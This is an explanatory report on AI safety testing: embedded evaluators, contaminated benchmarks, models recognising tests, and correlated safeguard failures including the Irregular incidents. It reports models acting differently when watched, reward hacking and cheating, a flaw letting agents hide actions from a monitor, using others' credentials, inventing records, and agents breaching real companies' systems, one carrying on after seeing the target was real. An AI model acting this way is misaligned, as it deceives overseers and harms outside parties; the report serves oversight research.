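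The testing bodies are small. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff. Developers also tend to use the same testing bodies. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that for o3 it had worked with the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. METR has also worked with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

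Much of this work has been brief. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together over a one-month window. METR also listed a project in March in which one staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities. *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* (Soni and Mehraj) describes a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI that summer. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, found a flaw that could have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring.

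These projects show that even a short test can be useful. They are weaker evidence of congestion, because a test may also be short or narrow when the developer limits access, and more testers would not remove that limit. More time would also not settle how a model will behave in ordinary use. Researchers interviewed in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) consider that behavior very hard to infer from tests.

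Confidentiality also reduces what other developers gain. OpenAI received a 61-page report from the summer exercise, while the public got a broad summary. Another developer with the same flaw in its monitoring could learn from the summary that such flaws exist, but probably would not learn enough to find its own.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Later that month six companies, including Google and Meta, signed a White House document in which they agreed to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

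In October Anthropic announced that METR staff were working inside the company. Reuters reported that six METR employees had office space, company equipment and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but not to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may criticise these in public as long as it does not reveal the redacted material. Other evaluators have more limited arrangements. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

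In September, Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and it is paying for the work. Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing significant commercial ties of this kind. Anthropic said in a company post, reported by CNBC, that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Pooled funding would suit a service that benefits everyone, and would make an evaluator less dependent on the company it evaluates.

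OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. As thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes them, they are narrower than Altman's pledge:

- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months, to assess whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower task than the broad survey it had proposed.
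- Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests, and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The blogger thezvi welcomes the work but points out that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, and that they lack an employee's freedom to talk to staff. OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reported that two of them said publicly that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

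If METR placed six people at each of the six companies that signed the White House document, it would need 36 people, or more than 70% of its full-time staff. It has money to grow. It raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024.

An evaluator can also lose access by working for several developers. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds its models' architecture for fear of leaks, since the evaluators may also work for other companies. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the embedded team is doing. These barriers protect trade secrets, but they make it harder for METR to use what it learns at one company when it tests another.

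## Shared safety tests and how they stop measuring

Anyone can run a published safety test on any number of models, whereas outside evaluators can work inside only a few companies at a time. But published tests are also the clearest candidate for a precaution that works less well as more developers adopt it, because a test measures safety only if models behave in it roughly as they would elsewhere.

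A shared safety test can stop measuring safety in several ways. Developers who know what the test contains can tune their models to it. Test questions and discussions of them can enter the public text that developers use to train later models. Models can also learn to recognise a test and behave differently during it.

### What a score measures

Designers of school and psychological tests have long split a score into a part they want to measure and a part they don't. For a safety test, the split is:

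score = true safety + test-specific gain

True safety here means how well the model would behave in real use, measured on the test's scale. The test-specific gain is the model's test score minus its true safety. It can be positive, for example because the model has memorized the answers, or negative.

The reliability of a test is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true safety. If true safety and the test-specific gain vary independently between models, their variances add up, so:

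reliability = variance of true safety ÷ (variance of true safety + variance of test-specific gain)

Reliability is 1 when the gain is the same for every model, and 0.5 when the gain varies as much as true safety does. In the table below, true safety has a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 10 points. The last column also assumes that true safety and the gain each follow a bell curve.

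| Standard deviation of the gain | Reliability | Chance that the higher-scoring of two models is safer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 5 | 0.8 | 85% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 75% |
| 20 | 0.2 | 65% |

Even a test with a reliability of 0.2 is better than a coin toss for picking the safer model. But buyers should discount the gaps between scores, because at a reliability of 0.5, a 10-point lead suggests a real lead of only 5 points on average.

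High reliability doesn't make a pass mark trustworthy. Suppose a regulator requires a score of 75, which only developer A's model deserves.

| Developer | True safety | Score if all gain 15 | Score if gains differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 95 | 82 |
| B | 70 | 85 | 90 |
| C | 60 | 75 | 85 |

When every developer gains 15 points from tuning, the ranking is still correct and the reliability is still 1, but all three models pass. When the gains are 2, 20 and 25 points, all three pass and the safest model also comes last. Equal tuning is therefore a problem for a regulator with a fixed pass mark, but not for a buyer who only wants to choose the safest model.

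The formula can also overestimate reliability, because true safety and the gain from tuning are often not independent. A developer with a less safe model has more to gain from tuning. If each of the three developers tunes its model until it scores 90, the scores no longer show which model is safest, but the formula would still give a reliability of 0.5 based on the variances of true safety and the gain.

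### Tuning to a known test

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. A developer can pass a safety test by making its model safer or by training it on examples that resemble the test, and the second often takes fewer resources.

A developer can even raise its score without training on the test. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks models by having people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The site let a few favoured companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied. In simulations, choosing the best of ten versions raised the top score by about 100 points. On the usual scale for such rankings, a lead of that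 size means voters should prefer the model about 64% of the time.

The researchers also submitted several versions of their own models to Chatbot Arena, and found that a company could gain from doing this even when the versions were identical or nearly so. Chance made some score higher than others, and the company could publish the highest-scoring one. Only some companies had this option, so the gains were unequal. Chatbot Arena measures popularity rather than safety, but the same selection would raise scores on any noisy safety test.

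Tuning a model to a test can also make it safer if the test is close enough to real use. After incidents with a model that worked on long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of it and built new tests from the failures. The company reports that improving on those tests led to safer behaviour once the model was in use again. OpenAI changed several other safeguards at the same time, so the tests may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the result is a reason to worry less about tuning itself than about tests that reward something other than safety.

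### Answers in the training data

The best-documented case of leaked answers is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in August 2024. It tests ability rather than safety, but OpenAI's safety policy relies on tracking that kind of ability. Each problem comes from a bug that programmers had already fixed in a public software project. The model receives the old code and a description of the bug, and passes if its fix satisfies tests it can't see.

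By February 2026 the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

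- In 35.5%, the hidden tests insisted on details that the description did not mention, such as the name of a function.
- In 18.8%, the tests also checked for features that the description did not ask for.
- The other 5.1% had a mixture of problems.

That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the whole set. A model that solved all the other problems but none of these would score about 84%, so the best models were already close to the highest score they could be expected to reach through skill alone.

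Memorized information could raise models' scores further. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly call for, and the model's written reasoning identified roughly which later version of the software had introduced it.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem, for up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems. Gemini did so for one problem when given only the problem's ID. Because GPT-5 had the answers while it asked the questions, OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 had not revealed too much in the worst cases.

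The audit is strong evidence that several developers had trained on the same test material. But OpenAI did not estimate how much memorization raised each model's score, so the audit does not show whether memorization changed the ranking.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer leaks and no model could recite a complete repair. The recommendation lasted less than five months. Leading models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and in July OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Automated reviewers working with a researcher had identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers had identified 249. If 30% is right, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks had tests so loose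 that incomplete repairs could pass.

The July audit found flaws in how SWE-bench Pro's tasks were constructed, and none of its findings involved leaks. Wide adoption did not cause these flaws, since the test would have been poor even if only one developer had used it.

A leak doesn't always raise scores much either. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) concerns a test of finding obscure information on the web. Answers had leaked through academic papers, blog posts and GitHub issues that a model could find while searching. In some cases Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the test and decrypted the answers. But when Anthropic improved its method of catching such cases, the model's best score working alone fell only from 83.97% to 83.73%. In a version where several agents worked together, Anthropic reran the 11 problems with flagged answers after removing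 the leaks, and the model still got 8 right.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Even if a test hasn't leaked, implausible emails from an invented company may be enough to give it away. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports evaluation awareness rates of 1% to 2% in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% in some experimental models trained with reinforcement learning, in which a grader rewards good results. It also describes models that searched for files with names like "grader.py" and reasoned about what the grader would reward. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

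Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reported that the research group Neo Research had found that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can detect safety tests, as some American models can.

Developers now report on evaluation awareness in the system cards they publish about new models. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal states during simulated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, these readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But the card gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, an omission that *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes.

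It is hard to measure even how often a model mentions being tested. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 did so more often than other recent models, while data from its automated auditing tool, Petri, suggested it did so less often. Thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic seemed confident the Petri result was wrong.

To find the test-specific gain, researchers have to change a model's awareness of being tested and see how its behaviour changes. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. Hobbhahn explained that the model then mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more. In a discussion of Ivanov's work, a reader quotes a similar experiment on a later Claude model. Suppressing one such representation moderately increased misaligned behaviour, though the rate was still lower than Sonnet 4.5's. Both results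 suggest that ordinary tests had made the models look safer than they were.

OpenAI has found a gap in the opposite direction, with models doing worse in a test than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in a test of whether AI agents respect warnings with how they behaved at similar moments in anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points across the six models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

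The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. But their guess about the purpose of the test mattered most. A model succeeded 61.3% of the time when it correctly guessed that it should respect the warning, compared with 22.8% when it took the warning for a malicious instruction that it was supposed to resist.

Those figures alone could reflect differences between the tasks, so Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference to its success rate. The rate rose when the agent was told the test's correct purpose and fell when it was told the wrong one. The researchers caution that they could match tests to real cases only approximately, and that six models are a small sample.

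A range this wide can affect how models rank. Two models that behaved equally well in real use could score 27 points apart on the test if one had the smallest gap in the study and the other the largest.

A small experiment on two Anthropic models shows the same danger. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave the models a task that they could cheat on, with and without an opening line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding the line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The newer model cheated less either way, but the line doubled its lead from 23 points to 46. A hypothetical third model that cheated 20% of the time with or without the line would be safer than Fable 5.2 when the line was absent, but would look worse in a test that included it. The experiment used a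 single artificial task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

Older models also differed in how they responded to oversight. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* reports an experiment on ten models that had to follow a rule at the expense of a value such as sympathy. The models followed the rule more often when told that someone might be monitoring them, by about 5 points for some and 50 for others.

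### Whether wide adoption does the harm

A single developer can make a public test useless for its own models by training them on the questions. Before testing Claude Opus 4.5 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, Anthropic trained it on both the public training questions and the public test questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) first said that the company had used only the training questions, but a correction published the same month added the test questions. A score on the public test would have been poor evidence of how the model handled new puzzles. The scores in the corrected card came from a semi-private set that the model had not trained on. Many developers can share a set like that as long as its questions stay out of their training data.

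A test can be contaminated even if no developer adopts it. The repairs in SWE-bench Verified were on the internet before the test existed, and many developers already trained models on the projects those repairs came from. Once a test is public, its answers can also enter a developer's training data through other people's discussions, even if that developer has never used the test.

Adoption does more harm through incentives, because developers have more reason to tune for a score that every customer compares. A regulator's pass mark would have the same effect even with only one developer, so the pressure to tune depends on the score's consequences as well as on how many companies take the test.

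Each additional developer also directly raises the risk that a held-out test, whose contents the testers keep secret, will leak. A tester who uses a developer's online service has to send it the questions. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of accidentally including them in its training data. With ten developers, the chance that at least one has trained on the questions is 40%. If that happens, the rankings may be wrong because only some models have seen the questions.

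Evaluation awareness has the weakest link to adoption. OpenAI says it increases with each generation of models, as more capable models more easily notice made-up data and inconsistent tools. A test that only one developer used would have the same problem. Published descriptions of tests may make the problem worse. But none of these studies compared the same test at different levels of adoption, so nobody has measured how much harm adoption does by itself.

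### What a common test provides

If every developer invented its own test, buyers couldn't compare the results. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* describes a tracker run by the security startup Gray Swan, which put many companies' models through the same 25 scenarios. The tracker measured reward hacking, in which a model exploits gaps in the scoring instead of doing the task. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A test-specific effect as large as the biggest gap in Hsu and Arnesen's study would not close that 62-point difference, but it could easily reverse the order of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, whose rate was 4.1%.

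A shared test also makes it harder for developers to choose a test that makes their model look safe. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing any given test by luck. A developer that runs ten independent tests and publishes only the best result has an 89% chance of reporting a pass. If everyone has to report the same test, the chance is 20%. This benefit disappears if the developer can test many versions of its model in private, as some companies could on Chatbot Arena.

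Finally, anyone can check a public test for errors. OpenAI found the faults in SWE-bench Verified because it could read the problems, the correct repairs and the tests hidden from the models. A broken item in a developer's private test may go unnoticed for years.

### Repairing or replacing a test

Testers can keep questions secret. They can protect the questions they publish with passwords or with canary strings, which are distinctive pieces of text that mark a file to be left out of training data. Canary strings work only if developers filter for them. OpenAI wants more tests that experts write privately, but admits these take a lot of resources.

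Secrecy also requires outsiders to trust the testers. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on organisations that hide some or all of an evaluation. It also points out that models can overfit to the format and subjects popular on Chatbot Arena, even though users write their own questions there. New questions therefore don't prevent overfitting if they are too similar to the old ones.

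Rotation, or replacing questions regularly, limits how long a leak can do damage. But new questions may be easier or harder than the old ones, which makes it hard to tell whether models have improved. Testers can keep some old questions for comparison, though those may have leaked. Rotation also takes a lot of expert work. To choose the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidates, and at least 16% of the chosen problems were still faulty. Replacing all 500 every year in the same way would take about 5,000 expert reviews a year.

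Developers are less able to tune a model to a specific test if outside testers choose the test and don't announce it in advance. The testers need enough time and access, which are already scarce. Outside testers can also check how well a developer's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, as planned in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

An unannounced test still has to look real to the model. Igor Ivanov says he has made tests for scheming that models could not distinguish from real use. OpenAI builds simulations from anonymised conversations with users, although inconsistent replies from simulated tools can still reveal that they are tests. Outsiders mostly have to rely on public conversations, and OpenAI warns that older ones may not reveal the same failures as its current private data.

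Developers could also train models to stop talking about tests, but Hobbhahn sees a risk that this would hide the models' awareness of being tested without removing it. It is safer to measure how much this awareness affects the results. A developer can suppress it inside the model, as Anthropic did, and publish the results with and without the suppression. This requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers often lack.

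Using several tests helps when each has a different weakness. Suppose each test has a reliability of 0.5. If the test-specific gains on different tests are independent, the average of two tests has a reliability of 0.67, and the average of four has 0.8. But if a model recognises all four tests and improves its behaviour by the same amount on each, the average has a reliability of 0.5, the same as a single test.

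Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in about 30% of runs on the benchmark that peralice's group is developing, compared with the 4.1% that Gray Swan recorded. The two tests used different scenarios, so the difference doesn't prove that either is wrong. But a regulator with a 10% limit would pass the model on Gray Swan's test and fail it on the other.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring of real behaviour and audits by AI agents that look for failures. The fixed tests are useful for comparing models and noticing when a new one has become worse. The audits found failures that a fixed test might miss, including models using someone else's credentials to finish a task and inventing records without telling the user. Monitoring avoids artificial scenarios, but it catches a failure only once the model is in use.

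## Using the same safeguard everywhere

Averaging four safety tests doesn't help if a model can detect that all four are tests, because they then fail together. Safeguards can also fail together. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault makes several systems fail at once. AI developers could share such a fault if they use the same alignment method (a way of training a model to behave as intended), the same filter for dangerous requests, the same training data or the same testing contractor.

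People usually compare using the same safeguard everywhere to planting identical crops, which one disease can destroy in every field. Farmers still plant identical crops because they do well in ordinary years, and developers may have equally good reasons to adopt whichever safeguard works best. The danger of sharing a safeguard depends largely on how many safeguards must fail before anyone is harmed.

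### When harm needs one failure and when it needs all

Suppose three developers use different safeguards against the same threat. Each fails 10% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that none fails is 0.9³, or 72.9%, so at least one fails 27.1% of the time. All three fail 0.1³, or 0.1%, of the time. Then a better safeguard appears, which fails only 5% of the time, and the developers switch to it one by one. Those that use it succeed or fail together.

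| Developers using the better safeguard | At least one developer's safeguard fails | All three developers' safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 23.05% | 0.05% |
| 2 | 14.5% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 5% | 5% |

If one failure is enough to cause harm, every switch makes the public safer. If harm requires all three developers to fail, the first switch helps a little, but the next two each make harm ten times as likely. In both cases, each developer has the same private reason to switch, which is that it halves its own failure rate.

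One failure is often enough to cause harm. Attackers who can choose their model need only one that will help them, and a single model can also cause an accident. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a single test run in which the company's Mythos 5 model caused harmful software to run on 15 real systems. Safeguards at other developers could not have prevented that.

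In other cases, people are safe as long as one developer's system works. Hugging Face, for instance, needed only one capable model that would help it investigate the July attack on its systems. Similarly, when one developer tests another's model, a flaw gets through only if both miss it, which is more likely if both use the same methods.

### How a better shared algorithm can leave everyone worse off

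Sharing can be harmful even when nothing unusual goes wrong. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that firms sharing a more accurate algorithm can make worse decisions, on average, than firms relying on their own less accurate judgement.

In their main model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each candidate is worth the same to both firms, but neither firm can see that worth directly, so each relies on a ranking that contains errors. A firm can use its own human evaluator, whose errors are independent of those made by the other firm's evaluator, or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

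If both firms use the algorithm, the one that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. If it used an independent evaluator instead, it would get that evaluator's first choice unless the other firm had already hired that person. That first choice can be better than the algorithm's second choice, even if the evaluator is slightly less accurate.

The result depends on two conditions:

- When two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate in either ranking is better on average than the second candidate in the same ranking.
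- The firm that hires second does better on average when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

If both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is some more accurate algorithm that creates a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm does better by using the algorithm whatever its rival does, but both would do better if both used people. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower.

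The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's worked cases are small. With two firms and three candidates, the firms hired people worth about 4% less in total when both used the algorithm. With three firms and four candidates, each firm got 0.551 on average with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. Kleinberg and Raghavan also constructed cases in which sharing turned a gain into a loss. But if the algorithm is much more accurate than people, sharing it is better. In one standard model of ranking errors, sharing has no effect, and in another, a firm can do better by using the same ranking as its rival.

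*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss from sharing an algorithm in a related hiring market, and concludes that sharing does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. It leaves open how large the loss could be in other models.

The hiring result applies only partly to AI safety, because two developers can repair the same flaw or use the same filter, whereas two firms can't hire the same person. It probably applies best to research that needs to be done only once. If every developer uses the same AI model to rank research ideas, the second developer takes the second-ranked idea, and nobody tries the good ideas that the model ranks too low.

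The same incentive applies more widely. A developer choosing the most accurate tool for itself has little reason to consider how much its independence benefited others. In the example above, when the last developer switches, its own failure rate falls, but the chance that all three fail rises from 0.5% to 5%.

### Whether alignment techniques fail together

The figure of 0.1% for three different safeguards assumes their failures are completely independent, which is unlikely. Reliability engineers often assume that some share of each system's failures comes from a common cause and that the rest are independent. In the next table, each of the three safeguards still fails 10% of the time.

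| Share of failures with a common cause | At least one fails | All three fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| One tenth | 25.6% | 1.1% |
| Half | 19.2% | 5.0% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

If a tenth of the failures have a common cause, joint failure is about ten times as likely as it would be if the failures were independent. If half do, three different safeguards all fail together as often as the single better one, which fails 5% of the time, and at least one of the three fails almost four times as often as that. Safeguards therefore have to differ in more than name or supplier for variety to help.

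The same problem affects defence in depth, the practice of using several layers of protection so that if one fails, others can still prevent harm. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the company's safeguards in these terms. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, it is 10%, the same as for one technique.

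Dung and Mai then examined seven alignment techniques to see which could fail under each of these conditions:

- Developers are unwilling or unable to accept the cost of safety, which is mainly lost performance.
- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- Models pretend to be aligned from early in training.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely, which researchers call emergent misalignment.
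- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing one.
- Models apply the lessons of alignment training in dangerous ways when they meet new situations.

The last column below gives the number of these conditions that Dung and Mai's summary table marks as a problem for each technique.

| Technique | How it is meant to work | Conditions under which it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training rewards the answers they prefer | 5 |
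| AI feedback | Another model gives the ratings, following written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A strong model learns from a weaker supervisor and comes to outperform it | 6 |
| Debate | Two models argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty | 2 |
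| Iterated amplification | A person divides hard tasks among weaker models, and a stronger model learns from the combined work | 2 |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |

The first three techniques fit easily into the usual way of training models, and they share five failure conditions. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these three alone carries high risk. Dangerous generalisation is the most widespread failure condition, affecting every technique except Scientist AI. Dung and Mai see promise in combining debate with representation engineering, since dangerous generalisation is the only condition in their table that affects both. Scientist AI and iterated amplification share few failure conditions with the techniques that reduce performance less, but they would probably reduce it so much that private developers would avoid them.

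This suggests that three developers could each use several techniques and still have little protection against a shared failure. Many developers already train their models with human feedback by default, so one developer's model may not be a very independent check on another's.

The counts are rough, however. They come from reasoning about how the techniques work, not from experiments, and Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory. It leaves out monitoring and safety testing, which might fail under different conditions. The counts also don't reflect how likely each condition is, and two techniques that can fail under the same condition may not fail on the same occasion. The summary table is sometimes inconsistent with the discussion. For instance, the table marks deception and collusion as not being problems for iterated amplification, while the discussion treats both as possible problems.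 Counting them would double that technique's total from two to four.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Researchers have measured how much models' errors overlap on ordinary tasks rather than on safety. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). They counted how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong, which excludes cases where models agree because both know the right answer.

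| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models gave the same wrong answer more often when they came from the same company, had the same architecture, or were similar in size. But more accurate models also did so more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. When a model from Google and one from the software company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

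Some questions have one tempting wrong answer, which would make even unrelated models agree. Mistakes in the answer key could have a similar effect, particularly among accurate models, because two models that both gave the right answer would be counted as making the same error. The 60% figure is also not the chance that both models are wrong, so it can't replace the shares of common failures in the earlier table.

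The overlap matters when one model checks another. Kim and colleagues had models judge other models' answers and found that each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it approved wrong answers that matched its own. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company. On Helm, when the judge and the other model both got a question wrong, the judge would on average approve the other model's answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if it chose among the wrong answers at random.

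In a simulation, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have got none. Some of the difference must reflect real agreement about who was suitable, since the firms were all filling the same job.

Kim and colleagues cite two studies done at about the same time as theirs. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and Wenger and Kenett found that models' responses to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do. All of these studies tested models from 2025 or earlier. If more accurate models still make more similar mistakes, today's models probably share more of their remaining errors, so using a rival's model to check a developer's own may be losing some of its value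 even as the models improve.

### The incidents at Irregular

In 2026 a fault at one contractor affected four large developers. Irregular, an Israeli startup, tests models' hacking abilities for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. During its tests, models from all four gained access to outside companies' real systems. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that Irregular had confirmed the four companies' disclosures concerned the same issue.

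Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the breaches to one test scenario. Irregular's engineers had invented a company for models to attack, without realising that its name matched a real internet domain. The test environment had internet access, but Anthropic and OpenAI had told their models that it did not, so the models could easily mistake the real company for part of the exercise. The real site lacked several common security practices, and Irregular says most leading models could easily get into it. The breaches are therefore poor evidence that the four developers' models share an unusual flaw.

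Anthropic's earliest cases date from April and Google's from May. Anthropic found its own in late July, when it searched 141,006 test runs after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. Anthropic disclosed its cases publicly on 30 July, OpenAI on 4 August and Meta within days. In Cyprus Mail's *Meta AI model hacks company during cybersecurity test* (2026), Irregular said Meta's case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" as Anthropic's. Google gave its account only in September. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google had not thought it needed to disclose the incidents publicly because they had not harmed the companies.

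Only some of the failures were common to the developers. Anthropic found breaches in three scenarios. Unintended internet access contributed to all three, but only one involved the matching company name.

The models also reacted differently to real targets. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, but carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but concluded that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model stopped when it realised that its target was real, and Google said Gemini did the same in all three of its cases. These are the companies' own accounts, and Anthropic warns that its three cases were not a controlled comparison. But they suggest that the fault removed one safeguard for every developer, while the models' own judgement was a separate safeguard that sometimes worked.

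Other incidents that summer had different causes. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in an environment that OpenAI ran. At the UK's AISI, testers had deliberately allowed internet access, and models from OpenAI and another developer went beyond the limits of the test. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues against treating such failures as if they were all alike. Counting the four developers' cases at Irregular as four independent failures would be just as misleading.

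Each breach was harmful by itself, so the incidents don't prove that sharing a contractor was a mistake. If four developers each built a test environment with an independent 10% chance of this kind of error, the chance of at least one error would be 34%. With one shared environment of the same quality, it would be 10%. The test results are a stronger reason to use several contractors. A fault in a shared contractor's environment could distort what all four developers believe about their models, and without a second tester they might have nothing to compare the results with.

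### More scrutiny and faster repair

Sharing a safeguard can also help developers find its flaws. If each of three developers uses its own safeguard and has a 10% chance each month of finding a hidden flaw in it, the flaw lasts ten months on average. If all three use the same safeguard and examine it independently, the chance that at least one finds the flaw is 27.1% a month, and the average falls to 3.7 months.

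That advantage depends on the developers checking for faults. Irregular had four large customers, yet the fault lasted from April until late July. Anthropic admits that it and Irregular could both have reviewed the records more thoroughly. The fault was also hard to spot. Irregular says that such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and that it typically has only 48 to 72 hours to complete its tests. A customer may also free ride by assuming that someone else has checked.

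Once Anthropic had found the fault, Irregular could quickly protect every customer by disabling one test, whereas four developers with separate environments would each have had to find their own mistake. Testers with separate environments can still share repairs. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes AISI made after pausing its riskiest hacking tests, including tighter controls on internet access and monitoring of tests as they run. AISI published them partly to help others doing similar work. Irregular also plans a white paper on good practice.

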